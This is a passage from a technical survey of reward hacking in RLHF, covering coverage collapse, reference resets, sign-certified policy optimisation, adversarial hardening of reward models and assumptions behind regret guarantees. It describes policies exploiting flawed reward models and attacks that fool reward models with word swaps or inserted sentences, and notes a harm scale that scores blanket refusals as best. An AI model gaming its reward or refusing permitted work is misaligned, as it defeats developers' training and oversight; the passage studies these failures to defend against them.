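The clinical experiment used DPO. The tilt minimises DPO's loss if the policy is flexible enough and there are enough Bradley-Terry labels. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case with a restricted family of policies in which DPO never leaves the reference policy, even with fresh samples, while reinforcement learning finds the best policy in the family.

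Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods have different objectives whenever the reference policy gives the worse response a much higher probability. This seems too strong, since the minimum of the DPO loss is still the tilted policy, which is the reference policy reweighted towards higher reward. But the tilted policy may also give the worse response a higher probability. If the worse response is 100 times likelier than the better one under the reference policy, and tilting multiplies the odds of the better response by 7, the worse one remains about 14 times likelier.

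The other main assumption is that the true reward and the recalibrated score both lie in the ball around the judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a developer typically can't verify this. They suggest setting M to roughly the root-mean-square difference between the judge and the true reward on the outputs of π_j, which already requires expert labels for some of those outputs.

A developer can make the assumption safe by choosing a large enough ball. In the clinical experiment, all scores lay between 0 and 1, M was 1 and S was at least 2, so the ball contained every possible true reward. But a large ball also makes the coverage factor huge. The acceptance rate of rejection sampling equals e^(−βS) · Z, so with β = 10 and 80% acceptance, Z is at least 390 million. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would then require a recalibration error below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is too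 small to establish with eight labels. The theorem motivates the choice of notes in this experiment but doesn't explain the measured improvement.

### Repeated rounds of fresh labels

The usual remedy for poor coverage is to retrain the reward model between rounds on fresh labels, which *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes as effective but expensive and time-consuming. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the timing of the rounds also matters. Labelling too often wastes information, but if labelling is too infrequent, the policy drifts to outputs that the reward model scores inaccurately.

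*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports four rounds of RLHF, each with 1,000 new comparisons labelled by a gold reward model. In the first round, the gold score became negative beyond a KL of about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL in the runs that restarted from the original model each round. This held even when the researchers trained each reward model on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, so the benefit came partly from which outputs were labelled, not just how many. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better still.

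The rounds didn't remove overoptimisation completely. Restarting the policy each round was the most reliable choice, since policies that continued from an overoptimised one often failed to recover. A developer who restarts the policy has to do a full training run in every round and discard the previous policy.

More frequent rounds of labelling and training can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model, using a larger reward model to simulate human raters. Their best method updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, it drew 16 responses and requested a comparison of the pair on which 100 small reward networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it performed as well as offline training with 200,000.

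The researchers also project a 1,000-fold saving at a million comparisons, but this is an extrapolation. Incremental updates avoid retraining from scratch, but collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 means waiting for raters more than 300 times. The simulated rater that labelled the comparisons also judged the final policies, so the usual limits of gold models apply.

Disagreement between reward networks shows in which situations a label would be informative, but not whether an optimised policy would visit those situations. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) addresses both for general reinforcement learning tasks. Its bound implies that labels should reduce uncertainty in the situations that the best policy visits. Its method approximates this by favouring uncertain situations from which the agent can reach high-value situations.

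*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* retrains the reward model on the old comparisons instead of collecting new labels, giving more weight to responses that the current policy favours. With a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model, the method's win rate was 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for PPO. However, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, which turns even a ratio of e^100 into 1.1. In a single-run comparison, measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one accounted for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. Reweighting also can't reveal errors on kinds of responses that nobody has labelled.

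Envelope sampling needs a judge-optimised model to choose which outputs to label, then a second training run against the corrected judge. One round of labelling the optimised model's outputs takes the same amount of training. Dandapanthula and colleagues didn't compare their method with several such rounds, and the simulation with four bad outputs suggests the comparison could be close. Once labels have corrected the output scored 8, the next optimised model would produce the one scored 5 about 96% of the time, so a second round would find it almost immediately. Each extra round would need another training run, while the envelope can find all four errors in one batch of labels.

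## Guarantees about individual training steps

The regret bounds for envelope sampling and for the max-min objective both assume that training reaches an exact optimum. Neither covers the individual steps of a real run, which matter because policy-gradient training learns from the current policy's own responses. If the policy has stopped giving a response, training can't reinforce it, even if the optimal policy would give it often.

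### How the best response disappears while reward rises

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang and colleagues prove their result about REINFORCE with one prompt and three kinds of response.

| Response | Base probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/6 | 1 |
| Second-best | 1/3 | 1 − 3ε |
| Worthless (about 1/ε of them) | 1/2 in total | 0 |

The optimiser, which has the true reward and exact gradients, must bring the average reward to within ε of the maximum and keep it there.

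The policy stores one adjustable number, a logit, for each response. Without a KL penalty, each step changes a response's logit by

learning rate · (probability of the response) · (its reward − average reward).

At the start, the average reward is about 0.5, so both good responses have rewards about 0.5 above average. But the second-best response is twice as likely as the best one, so its logit rises twice as fast.

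Let p, q and b be the probabilities of the best response, the second-best response and all the worthless responses combined. If ε and the learning rate are very small, b/p and b/q fall at the same rate, so b/p − b/q stays at its initial value of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. As training removes the worthless responses, b/q approaches zero and b/p approaches 1.5, so p falls along with b, to about two-thirds of its value. By the time b is 3%, p is about 2% and q about 95%. The average reward rises throughout, because it is almost exactly 1 − b.

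Huang and colleagues prove that p first falls to the order of e^(−1/(4√ε)), which they call coverage collapse. The size of this effect depends heavily on ε. The small advantage of the best response eventually reverses the decline, but only slowly, because each step is proportional to p.

| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−1/(4√ε)) | 0.08 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Proved range for p after the collapse | 2.7% to 57% | 5 × 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁰ |
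| Proved minimum number of steps, at a learning rate of 0.2 | 1 | 57 billion |
| Reward of the second-best response | 0.97 | 0.9997 |

At ε = 0.01, the theorem doesn't imply any collapse, because p starts at 17%, which is within the proved range. At ε = 0.0001, p falls below one in ten billion. But best-of-14 selection from the base model would already be accurate enough.

The theorem proves that training can be extremely slow to recover a response that the base model gave often, but the last row of the table shows that the loss of reward in this construction is tiny. After the collapse, the policy gives the second-best response almost every time, so the 57 billion steps would raise the average reward only from about 0.9997 to 0.9999.

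The loss can be larger when the two good responses differ more. In a demonstration, Huang and colleagues gave the second-best response a reward of 0.8 and the best one a base probability of 1/16. Training stalled for a long time, and the average reward first reached 0.99 at step 7,364.

### Why a KL penalty to the base model doesn't prevent it

These results include a KL penalty towards the base model. Reaching the target requires a penalty weight β of at most about 2.2ε, because a stronger penalty would keep the second-best response too common even at the optimum. A penalty this weak noticeably counteracts the decline of the best response only after that response has become extremely rare. Without a penalty, the proved collapse is deeper, and p must fall below 1.4% at ε = 0.01.

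At the largest β that allows the target, the exponential tilt gives the best response two-thirds of the time. Training ends at this tilt, but at ε = 0.0001 it first passes through a policy that almost never gives that response.

### What resetting the reference achieves

Huang and colleagues address this problem by dividing training into rounds and replacing the reference policy with the current policy at the start of each round. They can then use a strong KL penalty, which keeps each round easy to optimise, and the policy can still move far from the base model over many rounds.

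If every round reaches its exact optimum, the policy after t rounds is proportional to π₀ · exp(t · r/β), which is also the optimum of a single run with weight β/t. The best response never becomes less likely from one round to the next, and the regret after t rounds is at most β · log(C)/t, where C is the base model's response coverage, here 6.

In practice, each round only approximately reaches its optimum. The main theorem shows that T rounds still bring the regret down to β · log(2C)/T if each round ends close enough to its optimum. For most prompts (at least 79% when T = 100), every policy along the way also gives optimal responses at least half as often as the base model did.

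The theorem requires each training round to be very accurate. For the three-response example with ε = 0.01 and β = 1.4, it requires about 350 rounds, each ending within a KL divergence of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ of its target. For a version of PPO without clipping, Huang and colleagues prove that on the order of C/ε³ gradient steps are enough. Their proof covers policies with fixed features and adjustable linear weights, and assumes the reward is linear in the same features.

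For small enough ε, C/ε³ is far smaller than the exponential number of steps that a fixed reference needs. At ε = 0.0001, however, it is about 10¹³ even without its constants and logarithms, which is more than the 57 billion steps proved necessary with a fixed reference. The two theorems therefore don't show which method is faster at that accuracy. The demonstration is more direct evidence for resets. With a fixed reference, training took 7,364 steps to reach a reward of 0.99, compared with 2,911 when resetting every 100 steps and 520 when resetting every 10.

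### Resets when the reward model is wrong

The theorem about resets guarantees a high value of whatever reward the optimiser uses. If the reward model is flawed, the policy can achieve that value by exploiting the flaw. In the earlier example with one overrated response, twenty exact rounds with β = 1 produce the same policy as a single run with β = 0.05, which gives the bad response 99.6% of the time. Each round keeps the policy close to that round's reference, but nothing limits the total distance from the base model.

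Resets can still help when the reward model is imperfect. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they outperformed a KL penalty whose weight was lowered to β/i in round i. If the earlier rounds converged, both methods had the same optimum in every round, so a theory that considers only optima would predict no difference between them. The researchers attribute the advantage of resets to the policy staying near the region where the reward model had been accurate. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model, taking more steps between resets also improved the trade-off between KL and gold reward.

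The scores also affect how fast training moves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives the initial policy's responses nearly equal scores, both the proxy reward and the true reward rise slowly. For example, scores of 0.50 and 0.51 rank two equally likely responses in the same order as scores of 0 and 1, but the policy gradient is 100 times smaller. A more accurate reward model can therefore raise the true reward less than a less accurate one over a fixed number of steps, and the best reward model for one initial policy may not be the best for another.

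### Certifying the direction of an update

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) also studies single steps, but starts from errors in the reward model. Its method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), modifies Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO. For each prompt, Dr.GRPO samples a group of responses and computes each one's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. A positive advantage pushes the response's probability up, and a negative one pushes it down.

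The researchers assume that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign, which make training reinforce a response that it should suppress. They therefore ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of a given advantage.

The final layer of a typical reward model, called the head, scores a response as w · h plus a constant, where w is the head's weights and h is the response's list of features. Suppose the features stay fixed and w changes by a vector δ.

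1. The advantage A of a response changes by δ · (h − average h in the group).
2. By Cauchy-Schwarz, this change is at most the length of δ times the distance between h and the group's average.
3. The sign therefore can't flip as long as δ is shorter than

Δ = |A| / (distance of h from the group's average).

This Δ is the certified radius. It is small when the response scores close to the average or has unusual features.

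Training then multiplies each advantage by a weight of 1 − τ/Δ, where Δ is the response's radius and τ is a cutoff. Suppose that τ = 0.1 and two responses both have an advantage of 0.5. The first is at a distance of 2 from the average features, so its radius is 0.25, its weight is 0.6 and its new advantage is 0.3. The second is at a distance of 10, so its radius is 0.05, its weight is −1 and its new advantage is −0.5.

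The method reverses every update whose radius is below τ, rather than just shrinking it. The researchers set τ as a quantile of the radii in each batch. At the 40% quantile, which worked best for their smallest model, training reverses about 40% of the updates. Reversal applies to below-average scores as well as above-average ones, so a response with unusual features and a below-average score becomes more likely. Pessimism would not do this, because it never favours a response for having an uncertain score.

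### How much the method improved training

The experiments follow the gold-model design, and the proxy reward models are the same size as the policies. The table shows how often the gold model ranked the final policy's response above a reference response.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
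|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| UWO | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

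UWO penalises disagreement among three reward models, BSPO discourages responses outside the support of the reward model's training data, and AdvPO penalises uncertainty that it estimates from those data. SignCert-PO needs only the current reward model, and its steps took about as long as Dr.GRPO's.

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings, although some of its leads are within the variation between runs. Its clearest leads are in the first and fifth columns. In the second column, BSPO won by 12 points and SignCert-PO did no better than plain Dr.GRPO.

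SignCert-PO's 39-point gain over Dr.GRPO in the first column comes mostly from avoiding a late collapse. At its best point during training, Dr.GRPO had a win rate of 55.8%, compared with 62.1% for SignCert-PO. A developer who could stop Dr.GRPO at that point would therefore gain about 6 points by using SignCert-PO instead. Finding that point requires the gold score, but so did tuning every method in the table, including choosing the quantile. For the smallest model, SignCert-PO's win rate ranged from 20% at the 10% quantile to 60% at the 40% quantile.

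SignCert-PO also doesn't replace the KL penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both Dr.GRPO and SignCert-PO.

### Errors outside the certificate

The certificate would prove that a sign is correct only if the true reward is also a weighted sum of the same features, with weights less than Δ away from w. Nobody can check this condition for human judgement, and setting τ from a quantile doesn't estimate how wrong the reward model is.

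The certificate does not cover errors in the features. If a reward model gives almost the same features to a clinical note with a real blood pressure and one with an invented value, no small change to the head will separate them. Both notes' advantages could have large radii, and one of them could still be wrong.

Ono and colleagues also prove that the radius for changes to the head is at least as large as the approximate radius for changes to all the reward model's weights. A sign that looks safe when only the head changes may therefore flip under a smaller change elsewhere in the network.

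The experiments provide some evidence about these wider errors, because the researchers trained all the weights of their reward models and the proxies' mistakes weren't confined to the head. The proxy and gold models agreed more often on the sign of the advantage for responses with larger radii. The advantages of these responses also kept their sign more often when the researchers added random noise to all the weights, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But random noise is a mild test, because the systematic errors that an optimiser exploits can all point in the same direction.

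Agreement with the gold model is the more relevant evidence, though it has the usual limits of gold models. To partly address these, the researchers had a judge from an unrelated model family compare the smallest policies' summaries with the references. SignCert-PO's summaries won 43.7% of these comparisons, AdvPO's 25.1% and Dr.GRPO's 13.3%.

Most of the improvement comes from giving less weight to responses whose scores are close to the group's average, which doesn't depend on the certificate for the head. In the first setting, a variant that weighted responses only by the size of their advantage, ignoring the distance between features, reached 54.3%, compared with 60.0% for the full method and 21.0% for Dr.GRPO.

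The certificate also doesn't account for the size of errors. Suppose four responses have true rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the reward model scores the first one 9. The group's average score rises from 2 to 4, so the best response has an advantage of −1 instead of +1, although its own score is correct.

Training can follow a bad path even when every advantage has the correct sign. In Huang and colleagues' three-response example without a KL penalty, the best response has a positive advantage at every step, but its probability collapses because the second-best response's logit rises faster. Sign certification covers each response's own contribution to the update, not the combined effect of all the responses.

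In one of Ono and colleagues' tests, better agreement with the gold model came with worse results. They trained the reward model for the smallest policy on 2.3 million comparisons, enough for it to overfit. At all six quantiles, SignCert-PO kept the reward model's average accuracy on the policy's responses between 61% and 69%, compared with 60% for Dr.GRPO. But SignCert-PO's final win rates were 43% to 56%, compared with 64% for Dr.GRPO.

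## Reward models hardened by adversarial training

Unlike sign certification, adversarial training can also find errors in a reward model's features. A generator searches for poor responses that the reward model scores highly, a person or an automatic rule labels them as poor, and the developer retrains the reward model on the new labels. These steps then repeat with the retrained model.

Repeated rounds of RLHF also retrain the reward model on an optimised policy's outputs. But that policy is optimised only for high scores, which its outputs may deserve. An adversarial generator searches for outputs that the reward model scores too highly, so more of the new labels correct the reward model's mistakes. This requires some estimate of true quality, and the methods differ mainly in where that estimate comes from. Most of the evidence for them is experimental.

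### Finding errors through disagreement

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use a second reward model as the estimate. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write responses that the target model scores above average and the second model scores very low. The researchers keep the responses whose two scores differ by an unusually large amount and automatically label each one as worse than an ordinary response to the same prompt. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the method no longer finds such responses.

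Only large disagreements are informative. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among the adversarial policy's responses.

In a test with a gold model, the search found a response for each of 128 test prompts that the proxy scored above average and the gold model scored about two standard deviations or more below average. Training a policy against the proxy for three times the usual number of steps produced such responses for only 1.3% of prompts.

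The researchers also attacked three leading public reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human annotators confirmed 100%, 83% and 79% of the failures, in samples of about 50. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a 405-billion-parameter language model used as a judge confirmed only 24%, so the apparent success rate depends heavily on who checks the failures.

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether the hardened reward model trains better policies, using human comparisons and policies with 8 billion parameters. Two language models not involved in the training judged the results. Policies trained with Adv-RM kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model.

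In the gold-model experiment, however, Adv-RM only slightly raised the best score reached during training. Like SignCert-PO, it mainly prevents a late decline. It also triples the compute required, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse, possibly because the pairs were too similar to one another.

### Letting the reward model guide the search

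In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) propose REFORM, which needs no second reward model because it labels each response according to the policy that wrote it. A policy trained on human preferences writes presumably good responses, while the reward model steers it towards ones with low scores. Another policy, trained on reversed preferences, writes presumably bad responses, and the reward model steers it towards high scores. They generate these variants for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already fits best, then add the variants it ranks wrongly to the training data.

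In tests of REFORM on two safety datasets with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs each, both differences are smaller than one standard error. Retraining from scratch was necessary, since fine-tuning the existing reward model on only the new pairs cut accuracy from 68.8% to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

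The researchers then altered good responses by adding, misspelling or capitalising words, or by repeating phrases. On average, these changes reduced REFORM's accuracy less than an ordinary reward model's, although capitalisation was an exception. In the conference version, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report an average improvement of 35% to 45%.

The evidence about trained policies is weaker. Google's Gemini model rated their outputs as slightly less harmful with REFORM under best-of-16 selection, PPO and DPO. But best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.8, and the PPO runs stopped early, so neither optimises very strongly against the reward model. The harm scale also gives complete refusals the best mark, so a policy that refused every request would have scored perfectly.

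Adv-RM and REFORM can also label strange text in opposite ways. Adv-RM always labels it as worse than an ordinary response, while one of REFORM's examples labels a refusal full of misspellings as better than a fluent answer to a harmful request. Both labels can be correct, because the strange text is compared with a different kind of response in each case. But Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that REFORM's reward model then depends on the base policy to write well.

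*ARES* (2026) extends the adversarial training loop to the policy. It looks for prompts that expose weaknesses in the policy and the reward model at once, fine-tunes the reward model on them, then retrains the policy with the fine-tuned reward model. This improved results on several safety benchmarks.

### Robustness to one attack and not another

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, treat reward models and search engines' ranking models as the same kind of system because both score text. During training, they make a small change to each response and penalise the reward model if the changed version outscores the original. This doesn't require training a generator. Labelling the original as better is almost always right, because a random edit or an unrelated sentence rarely improves a response.

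The table shows how often attacks succeeded against a 3-billion-parameter reward model. An attack using any of the three kinds of edit succeeds if a rejected response outscores the preferred one within 512 steps. An inserted-sentence attack succeeds if an unrelated sentence raises a good response's score. The last column shows average accuracy on two benchmarks of ordinary comparisons.

| Trained against | Random edits | Gradient-guided word swaps | Word swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentences | Benchmark accuracy |
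|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Random edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Training against gradient-guided swaps or inserted sentences helped most against whichever attack was used in training. None of the methods trained against swaps proposed by a language model. Those swaps still succeeded 97% of the time against the combined model, although they needed 83 steps on average instead of 49. Training on paraphrases, which Wu and colleagues proposed as a remedy for rewording failures, did little. Tamber and colleagues also found that a smaller search budget for the attack makes a reward model look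 more robust than it is.

They then trained 8-billion-parameter policies and had Gemini compare the outputs on about 1,800 prompts. With the weaker of two KL penalties, the policy trained on the combined reward model won 46.3% of comparisons against one trained on the ordinary reward model and lost 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. Both differences are statistically significant but modest.

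The hardened reward models also kept policies closer to the reference, but this alone doesn't explain the gain. Strengthening the KL penalty has the same effect, yet with the ordinary reward model it lowered the win rate against the untrained policy from 55.5% to 52.5%. Policies trained on the ordinary reward model still beat the untrained one, so the experiment shows that hardening improves the result of moderate optimisation, not that it prevents a collapse.

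### An equilibrium need not be accurate

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, alternate between training a generator to corrupt individual steps of mathematical solutions and training a process reward model to detect the errors. A set of rules is used to check whether each altered step is wrong by comparing it with a reference solution. The reward model gains a point for each correct verdict and loses one for each mistake. The generator gains a point when the reward model accepts a wrong step, gets nothing when the reward model catches it, and loses a point if the altered step is still correct.

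The paper proves that this game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The proof requires finite sets of actions and continuous payoffs. A great many games meet these conditions, so the proof reveals little about this one. Juneja and colleagues state in a footnote that they don't claim to find the equilibrium.

A reward model can be useless even at equilibrium. Without the regularisation terms, there is an equilibrium in which the reward model rejects every step, and so would reject every correct solution. The generator can do no better than produce wrong steps, for a payoff of zero, and the reward model can't improve because it judges all of those steps correctly. In actual training, half of the reward model's examples are correct steps, which discourages this outcome, but the theorem's payoffs don't include those examples.

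A second theorem gives fast convergence to the equilibrium if the game is strongly monotone, which roughly means that the players' combined updates always move them towards it. The researchers argue that regularisation ensures this by making each player's payoff strongly concave in that player's own strategy, but such concavity doesn't guarantee strong monotonicity. Suppose that one player chooses x to maximise 2xy − x²/2 and the other chooses y to maximise 2xy − y²/2. Each payoff is strongly concave in that player's own choice, and the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. But at x = y = 1 both gradients equal 1, so gradient updates move both players away from the equilibrium.

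The argument would work in a zero-sum game, because the interaction terms would cancel, but this game isn't zero-sum. Strong enough regularisation would also make it work. Even then, the theorem would apply to the players' probabilities, not to the weights of a neural network.

The measured results are better than the theory. The researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems using several reward signals, and checked its final answers.

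| Reward signal | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.8% | 43.2% |
| Correct final answer only | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| Process reward model trained on tree-search data | 83.0% | 51.6% |
| Adversarially trained process reward model | 86.8% | 58.6% |

This result is good evidence that the hardened reward model trained a better policy, because the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. The gains were smaller when the reward model only guided existing models through a solution. Juneja and colleagues report an average advantage of 3.4 points over the tree-search reward model, but weighting the scores in their table equally gives 2.3.

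### The minimax framework

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, come closer to a guarantee about optimisation. They study learned simulators, which a policy can exploit much as it exploits a reward model, and then carry the argument over to RLHF. The objective is

min over reward models r, max over policies π: |average true reward under π − average of r under π|.

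An ordinary training loss measures the error on typical data. This objective instead measures it under whichever policy makes it largest.

For a single response, their main bound works like the inequality for C and the MSE. If no policy gives any response more than κ times as often as the data do, then

average error under π ≤ κ · (average error on the data), for every policy π.

Dann and colleagues call κ the critical bottleneck and note that the guarantee does not hold without coverage. If the set of policies is unrestricted, the coverage condition amounts to global coverage, which is unrealistic for long responses.

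They therefore let the data change during training. A second theorem bounds the worst-case gap by the highest total reward a policy could earn if its reward were the model's error. This turns the search for failures into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, provided someone can measure the error. A third result shows that if the learner and the process that chooses the data play a repeated game in which both sides' average regret shrinks to zero, their time-averaged strategies approach a solution of the regularised game. There is no such guarantee for neural networks trained by gradient steps.

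Part of the argument doesn't apply to the RLHF version, because the error is unknown there. Dann and colleagues instead suggest training a policy to maximise the current reward model and asking people to correct its outputs. But the highest-scoring response isn't always the most overrated one. Suppose response A has a score of 1 and a true reward of 1, while B has a score of 0.9 and a true reward of 0. The policy chooses A, people find nothing wrong, and B's error remains. That error does harm later if a policy can't easily produce A, or if retraining lowers A's score a little.

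The experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models. In five environments, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 in the regions that mattered most. In each of four other tests, policies trained entirely inside the learned simulator came close to the best possible performance in the real environment, while those from a conventionally trained simulator failed in three of the four. The method could get correct answers by querying the real environment, which makes labelling much easier than it is with human preferences.

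### Three assumptions that would give a guarantee

Adversarial training would support a regret bound under three assumptions:

1. The adversary can reach every relevant failure. Its set of possible policies includes the comparison policy and every policy that later optimisation might produce.
2. Its search finds the worst case, or at least a policy whose average error is within ε of the largest in that set.
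3. The labels are right, so they reveal the true size of that error.

If the final search finds an error of e, no policy in the set has an average error above e + ε. If the optimiser picks the policy with the highest proxy reward in the set, the regret is at most 2(e + ε).

The experiments fall short of each assumption. Adv-RM can't find a response that both of its reward models overrate. The generator for mathematics seldom produced solutions that apply a theorem where its conditions don't hold, and the trained reward model still accepted such solutions. REFORM found more failures with a wider search, but the researchers kept the narrow one because the extra responses were hard to read. When Adv-RM's search fails after two rounds, this may mean that few errors remain or that this search can no longer find them.

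### Ensembles and centred scores

Ensembles are an older defence that doesn't search for failures. The developer trains several reward models and uses their average score, or lowers the score when they disagree. According to Bukharin and colleagues, work that began in 2023 found that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. Models trained on the same comparisons tend to share mistakes, and a wrong score isn't lowered when the models agree on it.

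The weak correlation between disagreement and quality among ordinary responses suggests that the penalty also adds noise early in training. In Ono and colleagues' experiments, penalising disagreement did worse than no penalty in four of six settings. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments with human comparisons, Adv-RM gave more stable training than either averaging an ensemble or penalising its disagreement.

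Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, which Hong and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, changes only the training loss of a single reward model. It adds a penalty when the scores in a training batch don't add up to zero, which discourages extreme values. Policies trained on the resulting reward models agreed better with a gold preference model. But scores of 100 and −100 add up to zero, so the penalty, unlike clipping, doesn't guarantee the bounded reward that Song and colleagues' theorem needs.

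### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts training outcomes

Standard benchmarks such as RewardBench measure how often a reward model prefers the better of two existing responses, and can miss most of the benefit of adversarial training. Adv-RM raised the RewardBench score only from 83.3% to 84.0%, but policies could train with the resulting reward model two to three times as long before deteriorating.

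Tamber and colleagues found an even clearer mismatch. Their most strongly hardened 8-billion-parameter reward model had a higher loss on held-out comparisons than the ordinary one, but Gemini judged the policies trained on the hardened model to be better.

Benchmarks that alter the inputs, such as reWordBench, cover more kinds of response, but they test only the alterations on their list. The combined reward model almost always withstood sentence insertions, yet it failed 97% of the time against word swaps proposed by a language model. A benchmark that tested only sentence insertions would have rated it as nearly perfect.

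According to Bukharin and colleagues, the only reliable measure of robustness known so far is how long actual training runs before reward hacking appears. In their set-up, one measurement takes about 192 GPU-hours, six times as many as training the reward model. It also requires a trustworthy judge to recognise when the policy starts to get worse.

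## What the guarantees assume and whether the assumptions can be checked

Every guarantee in the eight cases depends on at least one assumption that a developer can't fully verify. In the table's last column, "direction" means the predicted effect appeared, "rate" means it grew or shrank about as fast as predicted, and "size" means the measured value was close to the calculated one.

| Case | What the theory bounds | Coverage assumption | Optimisation assumption | Other assumptions | What a developer can measure | Agreement with experiments |
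|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured overoptimisation (data bound) | Gain in true reward from M comparisons | A fixed chance that a response suits a prompt | Any method within a KL budget | Independent, normally distributed rewards | KL, but not the chance or the independence | Rate, with fitted constants |
| Pessimistic learning | Regret | The data cover the comparison policy | Exact max-min solution | Realisability, Bradley-Terry choices, bounded rewards | None of them fully | Direction, for some variants |
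| KL penalty | Regret, or true reward under a weak penalty | Coverage of every policy near the reference | Exact optimum | Bounded reward, or independent light-tailed errors | The bound on the reward, but not far tails | Direction, with artificially heavy tails |
| Chi-squared penalty | Regret, or gain over a base policy | Small chi-squared divergence for the relevant policy | Best fit to the data for χPO, none for correlated proxies | Realisability, or a known correlation | The correlation, roughly, from grades | Direction |
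| Best-of-N selection | Regret | Coverage of the comparison policy | None beyond following the procedure | Known MSE, bounded rewards | N exactly, the MSE from grades | Direction |
| Envelope sampling | Regret with a KL penalty | Labels cover every plausible tilt | Exact tilt | True reward within a ball around the judge | Token probabilities, but not the ball | Direction, against base-model labels |
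| Individual training steps | Regret after several rounds, or the sign of an update | The base model gives optimal responses often enough (rounds only) | Each round ends near its optimum (rounds only) | Accurate reward, or errors only in the reward model's head | The certified radius, but not the actual error | Direction |
| Adversarial training | Average error under any allowed policy | No response is far more common than in the data | The search finds the worst case | Correct labels for failures | Label quality, by audit | Direction, mostly without a theorem |

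No guarantee about reward matched an experimental result in size. The researchers usually compared methods with one another without calculating the bound for their own setting.

### Why some assumption is always needed

A reward model that made every assumption unnecessary would have to be essentially perfect. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. They set aside two uninteresting kinds of proxy: equivalent ones, which rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and trivial ones, which give every policy the same value. Their main theorem shows that every other proxy is hackable if the set of policies is rich enough to contain some policy together with all small variations of it. (The true reward must also be non-trivial.)

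A reward model can rank every response correctly and still give the worse of two policies a higher average score. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the reward model scores them 0, 0.6 and 1. A policy that gives the best response 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time has an average proxy reward and an average true reward of 0.55. A policy that always gives the middle response has a proxy reward of 0.6 but a true reward of 0.5, so switching to it raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

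For a single prompt, average reward is a weighted sum of the response probabilities, so it rises fastest in one direction, which depends on the reward function. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small change in the probabilities raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward. The directions are the same only if the true reward is a positive multiple of the proxy plus a constant.

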